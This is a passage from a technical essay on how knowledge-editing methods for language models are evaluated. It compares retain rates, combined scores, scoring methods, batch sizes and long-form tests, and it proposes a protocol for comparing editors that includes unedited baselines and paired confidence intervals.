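Huang and colleagues suggest that the edit stream may be closer to deployment than the test set. This is right if the stream consists of real user queries and future queries will resemble past ones. In their experiment, though, the edit set came from the training data of the same benchmarks as the test set, so there is no reason to think it is closer to deployment. Even with real queries, accuracy on fresh examples from the stream would measure the final model better than E does. Huang and colleagues recommend weighing all the metrics together.

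These views suit different situations, so they conflict less than they seem to. Before looking at the results, someone comparing editors has to decide which population matters and how much a changed answer should count against an editor.

### What a model scores with no editing at all

An unedited model has test and training retain rates of exactly 1, and perfect locality if locality means keeping the original predictions. These metrics can therefore show that an editor harmed the model, but a high score is no evidence that the editor improved it.

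An editor whose corrections don't last can drift towards the same scores. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty did this on FEVER. Its test retain rate was 1.002, but its edit retain rate was 0.16, meaning that the final model got 84% of the corrected claims wrong again. The task has only two labels, so each of those claims must have gone back to the label it had just before its edit. If editing had made the model's answers random, about half of the corrected claims would still have been right.

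The evidence for drift is weaker on zsRE, where fine-tuning had an edit retain rate of 0.14. A forgotten correction there may have become a new wrong answer, and the loss of 3.6 points on the training sample shows that the model had not returned to its starting point. But its test retain rate of 0.974 is still less impressive beside the 1.000 of an unedited model. Compared with the unedited model, fine-tuning lost about 144 correct answers on the test set and kept about 395 corrections, while Transformer-Patcher lost about 289 and kept about 2,240. For every 100 lasting corrections, fine-tuning had a net loss of 36 test answers and Transformer-Patcher had a net loss of 13.

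Including an unedited model in the table changes how other comparisons look, too. *UniEdit* (2025) found that GRACE's performance hardly changed over a long series of edits, but its generality scores were nearly identical to the unedited model's. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) ran four editors on Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits benchmark and scored the text that the models generated. The unedited GPT-J got 54.3%, and the best editor got 53.7%. Some of the questions ask for facts that an edit should leave alone, and the unedited model gets all of those right by design. Averaging these questions with the ones that test for changed facts can therefore put an unedited model ahead of an edited one.

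### Combining several metrics into one score

The next table ranks the two editors from the long zsRE run under different combinations of Huang and colleagues' metrics. The unedited model scores zero on both success and retained edits.

| Combined score | Unedited | Fine-tuning + KL | Transformer-Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of training and test retain rates | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.930 |
| Mean of these two and the success rate | 0.667 | 0.970 | 0.950 |
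| Mean of these three and the edit retain rate | 0.500 | 0.763 | 0.955 |
| Geometric mean of the same four | 0 | 0.598 | 0.955 |

Fine-tuning scores better on the second row and much worse on the third. If the other three metrics share the remaining weight equally, Transformer-Patcher ranks higher once the edit retain rate has more than about 2.4% of the weight. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on whether the comparison counts lasting corrections at all.

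De Cao and colleagues tried to avoid choosing weights for the metrics, since they couldn't say precisely how much each one matters. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which here makes every way of dividing the weight equally likely, and counted how often each editor had the higher weighted sum. Their full method beat all the baselines in about 97% of draws on fact-checking and 88% on question answering.

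This is more informative than a single average, but the result still depends on which metrics are included. For the two editors in the zsRE run, we can calculate the exact probability that each wins a draw from the differences in their scores. With the success rate and the two retain rates for training and test data, fine-tuning wins every draw because it is ahead on all three. If the generalization rate is added, Transformer-Patcher wins about 63% of draws. If the edit retain rate is added instead, it wins 93%, and with all five metrics it wins 98%.

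Lin and colleagues score editors by the plain average of four accuracies. Their unedited model scores 45.8%, well below every editor, so this metric does not reward leaving a model unedited. But held-out accuracy has only a quarter of the weight. EWC, which had the highest held-out accuracy, would overtake MaxLoss on the combined score only if the weight on held-out accuracy rose above 72%.

Several recent papers combine reliability, generality and locality in different ways. *DSCA* (2026), which edits models that process images and text, takes the arithmetic mean of five metrics. Two of the five measure locality against the original model, so an unedited model would score at least 0.40. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) uses the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes a common score for the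 CounterFact dataset, the harmonic mean, where one low score lowers the result even more than it lowers a geometric mean.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two editors. Fang and colleagues report the following scores for GRACE and WISE after 1,000 zsRE edits to Qwen-2.5-7B. The arithmetic and harmonic means are calculated from their figures.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
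|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| WISE | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

GRACE corrects the model's answer to the exact question in the edit, but to almost none of its rewordings. For most uses that is a serious failure, and the geometric mean reflects it. But this mean is very sensitive to small changes near zero. On Llama-3-8B, GRACE's generality went from 0.01 after 100 edits to 0.02 after 500, and its overall score rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Almost any reader would take that for progress, even though the editor still failed on 98% of rewordings, down from 99%.

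### Scoring methods and batch sizes

Pohl and colleagues tested how much an editor ranking depends on choices that papers often mention only briefly. They used 2,048 examples from each of four datasets to compare MEMIT, LoRA and two editors that put facts in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The in-context editor adds every edit in the batch, and the retrieval editor adds the four closest to the question.

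The first choice was how to score an answer. CounterFact's own method checks whether the new answer is more likely than the old one. A second method checks each token of the target answer separately, and a third looks for the answer anywhere in 20 generated tokens. The table gives accuracy for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits at a time.

| Editor | New answer likelier than old | Token by token | Answer appears in the text |
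|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 79.4% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Retrieval | 80.0% | 36.5% | 50.5% |
| MEMIT | 86.6% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| None | 61.4% | 9.5% | 20.0% |

Of the four editors, MEMIT ranks first by CounterFact's own method, fourth by the second method, and third by the last. Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT is worst by both of the other methods, but LoRA scores lower in the last column. A likely reason MEMIT's rank changes is that an edit can make the new answer more probable than the old one without making it the model's first choice.

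Searching generated text for the expected answer can produce false matches. In one example, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote about the Italian Parliament, then added that he was born in Rome, and the search counted this as a success. False matches became more common once the generated text was longer than about 30 tokens, and they raised the retrieval editor's score more than the in-context editor's.

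The second choice was how many edits to make at once. These are the results for GPT-J on RippleEdits, where the unedited model scored 54.3%:

| Editor | 1 edit | 64 edits | 2,048 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 72.9% | 47.6% | 45.3% |
| In-context | 72.9% | 43.8% | 39.0% |
| LoRA | 57.5% | 17.7% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT | 46.3% | 47.4% | 46.1% |

MEMIT moves from last place to first because the other editors' scores fall while its own hardly changes. It scores below the unedited model throughout, so someone who saw only the last column, without that baseline, would pick MEMIT without knowing that all four editors had lowered the score. Part of LoRA's collapse may come from tuning, since Pohl and colleagues chose its settings for batches of 16.

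A test of general ability is useful for comparing editors only if the unedited model scores clearly above chance on it. Most of the standard language tasks run on the edited models did not separate the editors, and on many of them the unedited model was already close to guessing. GPT-J, for example, scored 20.8% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. Differences between editors did appear on LAMBADA (completing a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), where the unedited model did much better.

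Both models in this study are old and small, so the exact rankings probably don't carry over to current models. But the study includes enough examples to show that changing the scoring method or the batch size can reverse a ranking.

### Short answers and longer texts

Most of these metrics cover a few words after a prompt, while people often use language models to write paragraphs. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which edited models wrote one passage about the subject of an edit and another about something closely related. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, the related passage would be about the Champ de Mars, the park next to the tower. Trained classifiers rated the passages from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how well they reflected the edit and how well they kept to other known facts.

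The ratings barely correlated with the usual short-answer scores, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.17 for reflecting the edit and −0.08 to 0.05 for keeping to other facts and for avoiding contradictions. On Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME raised the average rating for reflecting the edit from 2.2 to 5.4, but the rating for other facts about the subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9.

Human raters also preferred passages from the unedited model to passages from ROME on most qualities. This part of the study covered only 12 edits, and the raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Noisy ratings and short-answer scores that are nearly all close to 100% both lower the correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than Rosati and colleagues measured. It would have to be much stronger for short-answer scores to replace a test of longer writing, so operators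 whose users read paragraphs still need to test the model on paragraphs.

### A protocol for comparing editors

The following steps would show whether an editor improves a model on new questions and, if it does not, help to explain why.

1. Set aside a matched held-out set at random from the source of the edit set, with all wordings of a fact on the same side. It shows whether corrections help with new questions of the same kind when there is no distribution gap. The cost is fewer examples for editing and, for a deployed model, more labelling. Lin and colleagues point out that operators usually label only the errors that people report. Measuring broken answers requires labels for a random sample, including answers that nobody complained about.

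2. Build a separate target test set from the population that the model is meant to serve. If accuracy rises on the matched set and not on this one, a distribution gap becomes a plausible explanation. If it rises on neither, a gap cannot be the whole explanation. This means a second round of labelling, and someone has to decide in advance who the users are.

3. Report the original model's accuracy on both sets, because it determines how many errors there are to repair and how many right answers there are to break. This takes one run of the original model on each set.

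4. Count repaired answers, broken answers and wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. A single ratio such as the test retain rate hides all three. The counts need only the saved predictions of both models, plus a way to mark free-form answers. When Pohl and colleagues compared automatic marking with human judgements, a language model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the humans in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset. Marking errors can look like repairs or breaks, so identical answers to a question should always receive the same mark.

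5. Test the final model on every example the editor corrected, to get the edit retain rate, and on the original model's full list of mistakes. Without this step, an editor that forgets everything can look safe. It adds a few thousand questions at the end of a run.

6. Include the unedited model in every table and every combined score. The predictions from step 3 already cover most of this. If there is money for a training run, a model retrained on all the mistakes gives a useful upper reference point.

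7. Check both test sets for overlap with the training data and the edit set, by matching subjects and relations as well as exact wording. A model that learned a fact in other words has an advantage that says little about editing. The matching is cheap for datasets built from a database of facts, and laborious for free text. Reporting results separately for questions without overlap leaves a smaller sample.

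8. Repeat the run with the edits in different random orders, and give paired confidence intervals for the differences between editors.

Edit order can greatly affect an editor's score. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) sorted CounterFact edits by the size of the weight change they required. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit scored 82.8 when the small changes came first and 54.7 when the large changes came first. By 4,000 edits it scored between 50 and 53 in every order, so the order mainly affected how soon the editor failed. Random orders would probably differ less than these sorted ones, but they can still differ. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made the same 1,000 edits to a Mistral model in three orders, and its damage measure was 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. A standard 95% interval from these three results runs from about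 −0.03 to 0.22, which is too wide to be very useful, so it would be better to test five or ten orders.

Pairing makes the comparison on the test set more precise, because both models answer the same questions. If editing repairs R answers and breaks B out of n, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(R + B − (R − B)²/n) / n

Suppose editing repairs R = 300 of 10,000 answers and breaks B = 250. Accuracy rises by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval of about ±0.46 points. For a model that starts at 60%, treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would widen the interval to about ±1.36 points, too wide to distinguish the gain from zero. To compare two editors, let R be the number of questions only the first gets right and B the number only the second gets right. If a test set has several wordings of one fact, the analysis should resample whole facts, because the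 answers to those wordings are not independent.

Repeated runs take up most of the protocol's computing time. Transformer-Patcher took 18.9 seconds per zsRE edit on a V100 graphics processor, so one long run takes about 12 hours, and ten runs, each with a different edit order, take about five days.
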